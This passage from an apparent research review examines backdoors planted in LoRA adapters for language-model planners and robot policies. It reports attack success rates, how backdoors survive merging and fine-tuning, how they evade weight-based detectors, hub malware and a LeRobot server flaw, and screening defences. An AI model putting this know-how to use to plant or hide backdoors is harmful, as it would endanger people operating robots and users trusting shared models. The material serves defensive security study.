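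In tests with 100 rewordings of the request, the best FUSION adapter ran the script in 86% of cases and the best ordinarily poisoned adapter in 64%. Neither produced the download command in response to 100 unrelated requests. A robot whose planner can use a terminal could be vulnerable in the same way, but the attacker would be taking over the robot's computer rather than teaching the planner a wrong movement.

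The agent sometimes wrote the attacker's link without producing a command that would run. For one FUSION adapter, the link appeared in 55% of responses, but only 23% contained a working command. A robot's control program would similarly reject a malformed movement record, so an ASR based on matching words may overstate how often the robot would move.

FUSION also failed in a second case study, in which the agent was supposed to send a deceptive email. The researchers suggest that the email tool's standing instructions, which were longer, drew the model's attention away from the trigger. The standing instructions for robot planners are often long too.

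The wording of the trigger also mattered. Across variants that users might plausibly say, one FUSION adapter's success rate ranged from 95% for a close variant to 6% for a distant one. Variants that began with "please" averaged about 81%, and those phrased as questions averaged 46%.

### Whether the adapter stays useful

A malicious adapter spreads only if people want to use it. The attacks in *The Philosopher's Stone* lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most about four percentage points. Thirty graduate students in computer science compared clean and backdoored models' answers to ordinary questions. They rated the backdoored models' answers slightly better on average and couldn't reliably tell which model was malicious. The attacker's text appeared in fewer than 1% of responses to clean requests.

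Liu and colleagues object that these tests measure general ability rather than the specific skill people download an adapter for. In their tests of FUSION, commonsense accuracy on Llama 3.1 fell from 87.5% to 80.9%, and a score for imitating a television character fell from 26.8 to 6.1. They were comparing FUSION with their own attack, which did not always do better. On Mistral 7B, FUSION kept more of the programming skill than their recommended method (30.1% against 26.3%). Their objection is still sound, because few people would use a robot adapter that answers general questions well but can no longer plan kitchen tasks.

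### Three defences that fell short

Dong and colleagues tried to detect their malicious adapters from the weights alone by computing the largest singular value of certain adapter matrices, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The malicious adapters clustered together, away from most of the clean adapters collected from Hugging Face. But clean adapters trained with the same settings fell into the same cluster, so the test was probably detecting the training settings rather than the backdoor.

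They also scanned the models with 600 prompts from four language models. The defender knew what kind of request might contain the trigger, but not its wording. The scan worked best on a 33-billion-parameter FUSION model, where 22 of the 600 prompts (3.7%) produced the attacker's link, compared with 1% or less for the other models. Those 22 prompts resembled the real trigger, so a defender could perhaps refine them step by step to find it. The defender would also have to recognise the malicious output, which is easy for a suspicious link but harder for a slightly wrong movement.

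The third defence was to train the adapter further on clean data. After 3,750 steps, twice the length of the original training, the backdoors still worked most of the time. This is probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. The clean data came from the same collection as the attacker's training data, and an integrator's own data might change the adapter more. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that a short round of fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a downloaded adapter. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found more generally that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

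### Attacking an adapter without its training data

Many uploaders share an adapter without its training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this situation, where the attacker has only the adapter's weights, its settings and a public description of its task.

The attacker first creates a substitute dataset. A language model writes inputs that suit the task, and the downloaded adapter supplies the answers. To check that the inputs cover the adapter's range of behaviour, the attacker looks at the numbers that pass between the adapter's A and B matrices, which Chen and colleagues call "inline neurons". An adapter of rank 16 has 16 of them for each matrix it changes. For each input, the method records the four largest, four being the square root of the rank. The language model keeps producing variations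 until new inputs no longer bring any new neurons into the top four.

The attacker then trains an over-poisoned adapter on this dataset and merges it with the original. Unlike FUSION, which adds whole adapters, this attack chooses weights neuron by neuron. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to normal behaviour, preserves the clean version of the important ones and puts more of the backdoor into the others. The attacker can change the balance without retraining, to make the backdoor more reliable or to reduce accidental activations.

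Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six public adapters, including a chatbot, a medical adviser and one that writes database queries. It succeeded about as often as earlier attacks and, on four of the adapters, had 50% to 70% fewer accidental activations. This makes the backdoor harder to expose by trying odd requests, as MuTRAP's optimised triggers also do.

Creating the substitute dataset would be harder for a VLA adapter. A language model can write thousands of plausible questions, but a robot policy also needs camera images and joint positions that match them. The attacker could get these from a simulator or public robot datasets, then record the movements the adapter produces. It is an open question whether that would cover the adapter's behaviour well enough.

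### What carries over to robots

The results apply most directly to language-model planners. Xie and Wei-Kocsis attached their poisoned adapters to models from the same families as those in *LoRATK*, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Merging would probably be about as reliable at removing backdoors from a planner's adapter as from a chatbot's. The main reasons for doubt are that robots use fixed commands and strict formats, either of which could make a weakened backdoor fail.

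The effect of dilution in a VLA model probably depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that merging leaves a backdoor with a 90% chance of producing the attacker's movement at each step, and that the steps are independent. A malicious task that needs 20 correct steps would succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A backdoor that only has to open the gripper once during those 20 steps would almost certainly succeed. Real steps aren't independent, but merging should generally do more to stop a malicious task with many steps than a single harmful movement.

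The effect of a weakened backdoor also depends on the type of action head. The original OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 bins, so a weakened backdoor may fail completely, as in the toy example. A head with continuous outputs can produce a movement between the correct one and the attacker's, so a weakened backdoor might still move the arm part of the way towards the wrong place.

The robot may correct some of that error when it takes the next picture. Suppose the backdoor pushes the hand 0.5 centimetres sideways at every step and the policy corrects 20% of the existing error each time. The error settles at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 centimetres. If the integrator halves the adapter's scale and the push halves too, the error settles at 1.25 centimetres. That may be harmless when the robot is putting a cup on a large tray but not when it is inserting a plug. A backdoor that distorts the policy's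 perception of the scene may also disable the correction. A policy that carries out long chunks of movement has fewer chances to correct errors.

Models with continuous outputs can still have backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays*, a 2026 paper on text-to-image models, reports a 99.8% success rate for a standalone adapter that makes the model produce a chosen image when a trigger word appears. Many image generators refine random noise into a picture, much as SmolVLA's action expert refines noise into movements. But an image generator doesn't have to react to the consequences of its output, so this result is only weak evidence about closed-loop control.

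Robot adapter files may also contain fully retrained layers, such as the action expert in the SO-101 adapter described earlier. An integrator who merges two such files has to choose one action expert or average the two. Keeping the attacker's could preserve the backdoor even if merging heavily dilutes the LoRA matrices. Keeping the other one might break the backdoor, because that action expert never learned to respond to the attacker's altered signals, but it might also break the useful skill.

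An experiment on a VLA model could settle much of this. Researchers would train a backdoored adapter and a clean one on the same task, then merge each with one, two or four adapters trained by other people. They would test each merge at scales of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with and without the trigger, on a policy that outputs tokens and on one that outputs continuous movements. At 100 trials per condition, the experiment would take 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 9,600 simulated trials. Researchers would then run a smaller set on a physical arm.

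The clean adapter provides a baseline, since merging can make a robot clumsy even without a backdoor. If the attacker's chosen movement disappeared at scales where the useful skill survived, merging would offer some protection against that backdoor. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with a backdoor trained to survive merging, since FUSION did so where ordinary poisoning did not.

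## Observations of model hubs and robot software in use

Experiments assume that the victim downloads the poisoned adapter, but in practice the danger depends on how developers obtain their policies and whether anyone checks them first. Studies of model hubs and robot software examine real files and code, so they can show which attacks have already happened. However, they can find only what their tools detect, and most of those tools scan for malicious code rather than malicious behaviour.

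### How developers share and load robot policies

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 2,107,935 model repositories of all kinds on Hugging Face. Many robot policies reach users through LeRobot, which Cadene and colleagues designed to cover everything from motor commands to collecting and streaming datasets. LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Hugging Face listed 4,831 followers for the project in August. Stars and followers measure interest in LeRobot, not how many robots run a downloaded policy.

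A user can run someone else's policy with one command. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the announcement of the July release, gives an example with MolmoAct2, a VLA model from the Allen Institute for AI. The command includes the policy's hub name, the type of robot arm, the camera settings and the task "pick up the red cube". The arm can then attempt the task without further training.

LeRobot also makes it easy to send policies and data back to the hub. Its cloud-training option uploads the finished policy automatically. One mode for running a robot records continuously and uploads the recordings, and another saves human corrections for the next round of fine-tuning. If a backdoor fired during a recording and nobody removed the episode, the developer could train the same wrong movement into the next policy.

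The July release added more components that developers might take from other people, including two pretrained reward models and policies trained with world models. The reward models score a robot's performance from video. Developers can use those scores to weight demonstrations in training, so a compromised reward model could give bad demonstrations more influence. Outside developers can also distribute a new type of policy as an installable package, without submitting its code to LeRobot's maintainers.

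Hugging Face scans every upload automatically. Siddiq and colleagues list its scanners as ClamAV for malware, PickleScan for dangerous model files, TruffleHog for leaked passwords, and tools from the companies Protect AI and JFrog. A verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models. None of the five hubs in their study isolates a model's custom code while it loads.

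LeRobot's developers test some policies. For example, they checked that their version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. This test can catch conversion errors, but an accurate copy would also reproduce any backdoor in the original.

### Three risks that reports often blur

A headline about a "malicious model" or a "vulnerable robot" could refer to any of the problems in this table.

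| Risk | What sets it off | What the attacker gains | Seen in the wild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file or repository | Someone loads or runs the model | Control of the computer | Yes, on Hugging Face |
| A flaw in the software that serves a policy | The attacker sends data over a network | Control of the computer | The flaw was in released software, but the official record from April 2026 notes only a demonstration of an attack |
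| A backdoor in the weights | The trigger appears in the scene, the instruction or the robot's state | A wrong plan or movement | The hub studies described below report no case |

The first two often involve pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run any program on the computer that opens the file. A backdoor in the weights doesn't need pickle or any other executable code.

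### The LeRobot server flaw

A large policy may need a graphics card that the robot can't carry, so LeRobot can run the policy on a separate computer. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains that the robot's program sends the latest observation to a policy server and receives new actions while the robot is still carrying out earlier ones. The robot maker Trossen Robotics recommends this setup for slow VLA models such as π0.5 and SmolVLA in its guide *Async Inference*.

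The two programs exchanged pickle data over an unencrypted connection and didn't check who was sending it. An attacker who could reach either program over the network could send it a specially made message and run any code on its computer, whether that was the server or the robot's own computer. The official record of the flaw, VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-25874.

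VulnCheck, a security company, rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on version 4 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* lists a version 3 score of 9.8. Both scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often attacks happen. On 24 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a proof of concept but no active exploitation. Shodan also lists an EPSS score of 0.002, which means an estimated 0.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

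According to The Hacker News, a researcher first reported the flaw in December 2025, and the LeRobot team replied in January that the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the same flaw independently and confirmed it in version 0.4.3. The official record, published on 23 April 2026, covers every version through 0.5.1. No patch existed at that point, and the team planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0. The security firm SecureLayer7 says a proposed patch replaces pickle with JSON and safetensors, a format that holds only numerical data.

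It is unclear whether the fix arrived as planned. Hugging Face released version 0.6.0 on 7 July, and its announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, still gave the affected range as "through 0.5.1" after an update on 16 July. That range would be consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but VulnCheck set the limit in April, before 0.6.0 came out, according to the change history at NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. None of these records confirms the fix, so an operator should check the installed code and keep the server off open networks. In the July announcement, Hugging Face also tells anyone who needs the older GR00T N1.5 model to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which is an affected version.

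This is a network flaw, so a robot with a clean policy was just as exposed. A firewall that blocked strangers from reaching the server would have prevented the attack, but it would not stop a backdoored adapter from making the arm drop a cup when a certain sticker is on the table. An intruder who controlled the server could also replace the policy with a backdoored one or send the robot harmful movements directly.

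### What researchers have found on the hubs

An uploader who has designed a new kind of network layer has to supply the Python code that runs it along with the model's weights. The user allows this code to run by turning on an option such as "trust remote code", and it then has the same privileges as the user's other programs.

Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom loading code is by searching repositories for the tags and file names that indicate it. They found it in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other large hubs. Every model on two much smaller hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, used custom code. The researchers then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run while a model loads, and checked those with three code analysers and a tool that matches known malware signatures.

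Most of the findings were careless programming. One analyser, Bandit, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were "assert" statements, a common and usually low-risk way to check assumptions in code. The malware tool matched 2,562 repositories, and 83% of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. The study therefore shows how many uploaders could run code on a user's computer, but not how many have abused that access.

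Siddiq and colleagues also analysed about 600 developer discussions and found that many users wrongly believed the "trust" option only allowed the software to read a model's description. A robot developer with the same misunderstanding might run a stranger's code on the computer that controls the robot's arm.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. They also found flagged models in 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face and identified 419 models that people had fine-tuned from flagged ones.

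A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The model with the most references was one that Hugging Face made for software testing. False alarms are also common. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. Protect AI's database may be more accurate than those four scanners combined, but its 16,977 flagged models can't all be assumed to be attacks.

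The database's "backdoor" category refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture, the structure of its calculations, that alter the output when a trigger appears. The backdoors in the LoRA experiments consist only of trained weight values and leave the architecture unchanged, so this category does not cover them.

The 419 fine-tuned models indicate how far a weight backdoor might spread. A backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning, as Zhou and colleagues showed with INFUSE, whereas malicious code in a model file doesn't normally pass to a fine-tuned copy because the training software saves the new weights in a new file. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 models, but a scan for malicious files would not show whether the others had inherited a weight backdoor.

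Nguyen and colleagues also searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories for recurring patterns in how developers load flagged models. None of the patterns included a step to verify the model's origin. Only seven of the repositories were classed under PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, so the finding mainly concerns people who download whole models.

### Malware that posed as a LoRA adapter

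Ali and Case looked for models that attack the computer that loads them. Their system, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated environment, gives it artificial input where needed and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to the internet. It then compares those requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

ModelShield scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 scanned there. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware.

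One malicious file was disguised as a Qwen2 language model. A model of its claimed size should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes and contained a command that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, though some of those downloads may have been automated.

The other posed as a LoRA adapter, with two files named like ordinary adapter weights. When loaded, the files ran commands that identified the user and the computer, read the list of user accounts, and sent the information to outside servers. The attack had nothing to do with how a model behaves, and it would have worked even if nobody had attached the adapter to a base model.

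Existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all 41. ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models confirmed by inspection in the 10,000-model sample, so the true number in the larger scan was probably higher than 41. Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models, and found another 105 malicious ones. They describe two of these as real-world malware as well.

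ModelShield would not detect a backdoor in a robot policy's weights, because the trigger changes only how the robot moves. The policy still takes in an image and returns numbers, which requires no suspicious request to the operating system.

### What file checks can establish

An uploader who has planted a backdoor in an adapter for putting cups on trays can still pass every common check on the file.

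The uploader can save the adapter in safetensors format. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that such a file contains a short header and raw numbers, so loading it can't run code. LeRobot already saves policies this way, and the format would have blocked the payload in the fake LoRA adapter. But a LoRA adapter's matrices are only numbers, so the format can also store harmful ones. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* says that the format's move to the PyTorch Foundation gives developers "a trusted path to production". That is reasonable if "trusted" means free of hidden code, but the format doesn't ensure that a robot will behave safely.

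Formats that store a whole model, rather than just its weights, are harder to secure. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loading methods that their developers promote as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws that allowed an attacker to run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a machine-learning library. They also surveyed practitioners and found that security labels such as "safe mode" made them more confident than the protection justified.

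A hub scan would probably find no threat in the cup adapter either, because the adapter contains no malicious code. A clean result means that the scanner didn't recognise a threat, and the 29% detection rate shows that this can be weak evidence of safety even for ordinary malware.

The integrator could pin the adapter, which means always downloading one exact version. If someone later broke into the uploader's account and replaced the file, the integrator would still get the old one. Many developers skip this step. In the Hugging Face code that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, Bandit's rule for missing version pins flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version already contains a backdoor.

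A digital signature can show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key, and anyone can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a model-signing specification. Signing makes it harder to impersonate a trusted laboratory, and after an attack it could help investigators find every robot that uses the same file. But the cup adapter's uploader can validly sign their own file, so a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor.

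The integrator would then have an adapter that contains no executable code, passes the hub's scan, hasn't changed since its release and comes from the person who signed it. The arm would still drop the cup whenever the sticker was in view. Someone would have to test the arm's behaviour or analyse the weights to find this out.

### Whether anyone has used a weight backdoor

None of the three hub studies reports a robot policy or adapter with a backdoor in its weights, but none was designed to find one. The robot security surveys mostly cover attacks by researchers rather than incidents. A confirmed case could therefore exist without appearing in any of this work.

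When few people are looking for backdoored robot adapters, a lack of public reports is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that at least one is on a public hub, and thinks that if one were there, the chance that anyone would have found and reported it is 5%. With no reports, that belief should fall to (0.10 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90), or about 9.5%. If hubs tested adapters so thoroughly that the chance of a report was 90%, a lack of reports would reduce it to about 1.1%. The 10% and 5% starting figures are invented for illustration.

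A backdoor would probably go undiscovered. Ordinary tests may never include the trigger, and an owner may blame a later failure on an unreliable policy. The incomplete records that Gong and colleagues described would also make it harder to trace similar accidents to one adapter.

Weight backdoors may also be rare because attackers have easier options. Malicious code works as soon as someone loads or runs the file and can steal passwords from any computer, whereas a weight backdoor requires training, a trigger and a robot worth attacking. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said in January that people had so far used the software mainly for research and prototyping. An attacker gains little from making a hobbyist's robot arm drop a cup, but would have more reason to attack once companies run shared policies in warehouses or hospitals.

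## Tests of screening adapters before deployment

File scans and signatures can't rule out a backdoor in an adapter's weights. An integrator who has downloaded the cup-and-tray adapter can look for one in two other ways. The first is to examine the weights, which can take seconds and doesn't require guessing the trigger, but works only if backdoored adapters differ measurably from clean ones. The second is to run the adapter on probe inputs, test inputs that might contain the trigger or something close to it. This gives direct evidence of bad behaviour, but only if a probe sets off the backdoor.

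Two rates describe how well a screening test works. The detection rate is the share of backdoored adapters it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean adapters it flags.

### A score from singular values

Each LoRA correction BA is a matrix, and multiplying a vector by it stretches the vector by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. A rank-16 correction has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

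Suppose one correction has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. The strongest direction accounts for 80% of the sum in the first correction and 40% in the second. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response, so training may store it mostly in one strong direction, while an ordinary skill may need several.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, turn this idea into a score. They take the corrections to the four attention matrices in one layer and calculate five numbers for each:

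- **Largest singular value:** 8 and 4 in the example.
- **Overall size:** the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or 8.1 and 5.8.
- **Concentration:** the largest singular value's share of the total, or 0.8 and 0.4.
- **Entropy:** a measure of how evenly the total is spread, or 0.64 and 1.09.
- **Kurtosis:** a measure of whether a few entries in the matrix are much larger than the rest.

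Four matrices give 20 numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights on adapters they know to be clean or backdoored, then place the cut-off between the two groups' scores.

The researchers built a separate detector for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. Together, the detectors flagged all 150 backdoored adapters and none of the 150 clean ones. With only 150 clean adapters tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly still be as high as about 2%.

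The test adapters closely resembled the ones the detectors were trained on, with the same two kinds of trigger (a rare string and an ordinary-looking phrase) and the same range of poisoning rates (1% to 5%). So the results don't show how the method would perform on an unfamiliar attack. The paper also doesn't say which tasks the backdoored adapters performed. If those tasks differed from the clean adapters' tasks, the detectors may partly have learned to tell tasks apart. Dong and colleagues' simpler singular-value test had a similar problem, since it seems to have detected differences in training settings.

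The most informative number also differed between base models. It was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a detector built for one model can't be expected to work on another. The researchers applied LoRA at a single layer, and clean and backdoored adapters were much harder to separate when that was layer 3 or 9 instead of layer 21. OpenVLA's developers apply LoRA to every linear layer, and nobody knows which of those layers would show a robot backdoor most clearly.

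### A classifier that learns from the weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones, without choosing the statistics in advance.

PEFTGuard first multiplies B by A for two attention matrices in every layer, so that adapters of different ranks produce matrices of the same size. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses the matrices by passing small filters over them, and PEFTGuard's remaining layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

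The researchers trained 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They trained a separate PEFTGuard classifier for each of seven base models. When the backdoors in the test adapters were of the same kind as those in the training adapters, PEFTGuard classified 98% to 100% of the test adapters correctly. In one experiment, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. On a sentiment-classification task, PEFTGuard reached 99%, while four older detectors scored between 50% and 88%.

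Sun and colleagues report PEFTGuard's accuracy rather than separate detection and false-alarm rates, and the same accuracy can result from different errors. If half the test adapters are clean, 98.3% accuracy could mean that PEFTGuard misses 3.3% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, or that it finds every backdoor but flags 3.3% of clean adapters.

Unfamiliar attacks were much harder to detect. The researchers used four kinds of trigger for a news-classification task: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They trained a classifier on each kind and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In the remaining one, a classifier trained on sentence structure scored 95% on writing style.

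Training on several attacks made classifiers much better at detecting an attack they had not seen. The researchers trained classifiers on three of the four attacks, using a method that groups adapters of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three such classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth attack was between 90% and 95%. This is good evidence that a varied training set matters, but all four attacks poisoned text data for the same task. A backdoor that makes a robot arm open its gripper differs much more from these attacks than one triggered by a biblical style differs from one triggered by a rare word.

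A classifier also needs retraining when a new base model has matrices of a different size. Even on the same base model, the method used to train the adapter can matter. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, and it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters made no errors, so the backdoors left a pattern in the weights that differed from the one in ordinary LoRA.

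Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard against an attacker who has the same training data and builds a copy of the classifier. The attacker makes small changes to a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. One version of this attack evaded PEFTGuard every time and left ordinary accuracy at 97%, but the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from nearly 100% to 46%. The researchers consider that a substantial loss for the attacker. However, ASR varied so widely that some adapters probably kept most of their backdoor's effectiveness. An attacker could make a batch, test them all and upload only those with the highest ASR.

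### How little poisoned data was enough

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, examined both the weights and the behaviour of the same adapters, which detect prompt injections (text that tries to override a language model's instructions). Each adapter should label a prompt "injection" or "benign", but the backdoor makes it label an injection as benign whenever the prompt begins with a citation of a particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards.

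Lelle added between 3 and 50 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. The table gives the ASR for two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model at LoRA rank 16. Most figures are averages over three training runs, but those for 5, 10 and 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, and for 20 and 25 on the larger one, come from single runs.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | ASR, 1.5 billion parameters | ASR, 7 billion parameters |
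|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 100% |
| 23 | 4.0% | 92% | not tested |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |

A reliable backdoor required about 4% poisoned data for the smaller model and less than 3% for the larger one. (The paper gives 4.2% for 25 examples, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%.) With intermediate amounts, the result depended heavily on chance. Three runs on the larger model with five poisoned examples gave success rates from 3% to 58%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

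The ASR also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, it averaged 53% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. In *AttackVLA*'s robot experiments, a lower rank reduced clean performance as well as the ASR. Labelling a prompt with one of two words is much simpler than moving an arm, so that skill may fit in a small adapter and leave little room for a backdoor. However, the uploader chooses the rank and could also add more poisoned examples.

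### Words that also set off the backdoor

Lelle then tested whether other text could activate the backdoor. The table gives results for adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples on Qwen 1.5B and on Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama column averages the two adapters in which the backdoor worked well and excludes a third adapter, in which it worked only about 30% of the time.

| Text placed before the prompt | ASR, Qwen | ASR, Llama |
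|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 94% |
| A different RFC and section number | 92% | 24% |
| Another technical standard in the same format | 20% | 46% |
| A legal citation | 3% | 47% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 21% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the format of a citation. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, responded to "per", the first word of the trigger. Text that started with a lower-case "per" set off the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other text. Even a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory" set it off, probably because Llama splits that word into pieces, the first of which is "per".

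A longer trigger that claimed an administrator's authority produced a third pattern on Qwen. The ASR averaged 79% with the exact phrase and stayed between 58% and 70% with slight rewordings, but other kinds of text had little effect. The phrase has no rare word like "RFC", so the adapter may have had to learn the whole combination of words.

A defender therefore has to try an input that the model treats as similar to the trigger, but not necessarily the exact trigger. Which inputs count as similar depends on both the trigger and the base model, and nobody can yet predict this.

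### The layers responsible

Lelle tested where the Qwen backdoor operates by running a backdoored adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replacing some of its internal signals with those from a clean adapter. If the backdoor stops working, the replaced signals were necessary for it.

Lelle cut the ASR from 73% to 3% by replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in each of layers 18 to 21. Replacing another feed-forward signal in layers 17 to 20 cut it to 10%, while replacing an attention signal never brought it below 47%. The feed-forward effects were strongest between about layers 14 and 25, out of 28. The experiment compared only one backdoored adapter with one clean one, but its results agree with the finding in *LoRATK* that backdoors depend more on feed-forward layers than on attention layers.

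Both weight scanners, the singular-value method and PEFTGuard, analyse only attention matrices. If a *LoRATK* attacker adds a feed-forward-only backdoor to an adapter that changes only attention layers, those matrices stay the same, so each scanner must give the clean and backdoored versions the same score. Developers could extend the scanners to feed-forward matrices, but they would have to train and test them again.

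### Why the behavioural test transferred

Lelle's behavioural detector places each of about 20 short texts in front of 60 known injections and counts how often the adapter labels the injections benign. It calculates the average rate across the texts and the gap between the highest rate and that average. If one text succeeds 60% of the time and the other 19 never do, the average is 3% and the gap is 57 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the adapter responds to one text, while a high average suggests that it responds to many.

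Lelle set the cut-offs just high enough to clear four clean adapters, at a gap of 2.5 points or an average of 0.8%. The detector then flagged all 30 backdoored adapters in the main test, even when the probes included other RFC citations but not the exact trigger. With no RFC citations in the probes, and with cut-offs reset for the shorter probe list, it flagged 25 by the gap and 26 by the average. It missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable.

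The administrator trigger was harder to detect. When the probes contained nothing similar to it, the gap didn't separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. The average clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was at the cut-off.

The same cut-offs worked on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, probably because the detector measures a share of answers, which is comparable across base models. An irrelevant citation rarely changes a clean adapter's answer, whether the model is large or small. The gap for a clean adapter was 1.5 points on Qwen 1.5B, 1.6 on Qwen 7B and 1.2 on Llama 1B.

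Lelle's weight statistic measures how much the size of the correction varies across the adapter's matrices. The normal amount of variation depends on the base model and the rank, so the statistic has no common scale across them.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
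| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 |

At rank 16 on the smaller model, a cut-off of 10.52 perfectly separates backdoored adapters from clean ones. The same cut-off would miss every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. A defender can avoid these errors by reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and using a different cut-off for each rank.

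On Qwen 7B, a new cut-off doesn't help because the statistic's ranges for clean and backdoored adapters overlap. The random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoned data did. Of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried on that model, the best flagged only 9 of 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. On Llama 1B, the original statistic failed, but the average size of the corrections separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

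Lelle also found that measures of singular-value concentration did little better than chance, while measures of size worked well on Qwen 1.5B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found almost the reverse, with concentration more informative than size. They studied different models and only attention matrices, which may explain the disagreement. Still, the disagreement suggests that backdoors have no single weight signature that a scanner could look for in every adapter.

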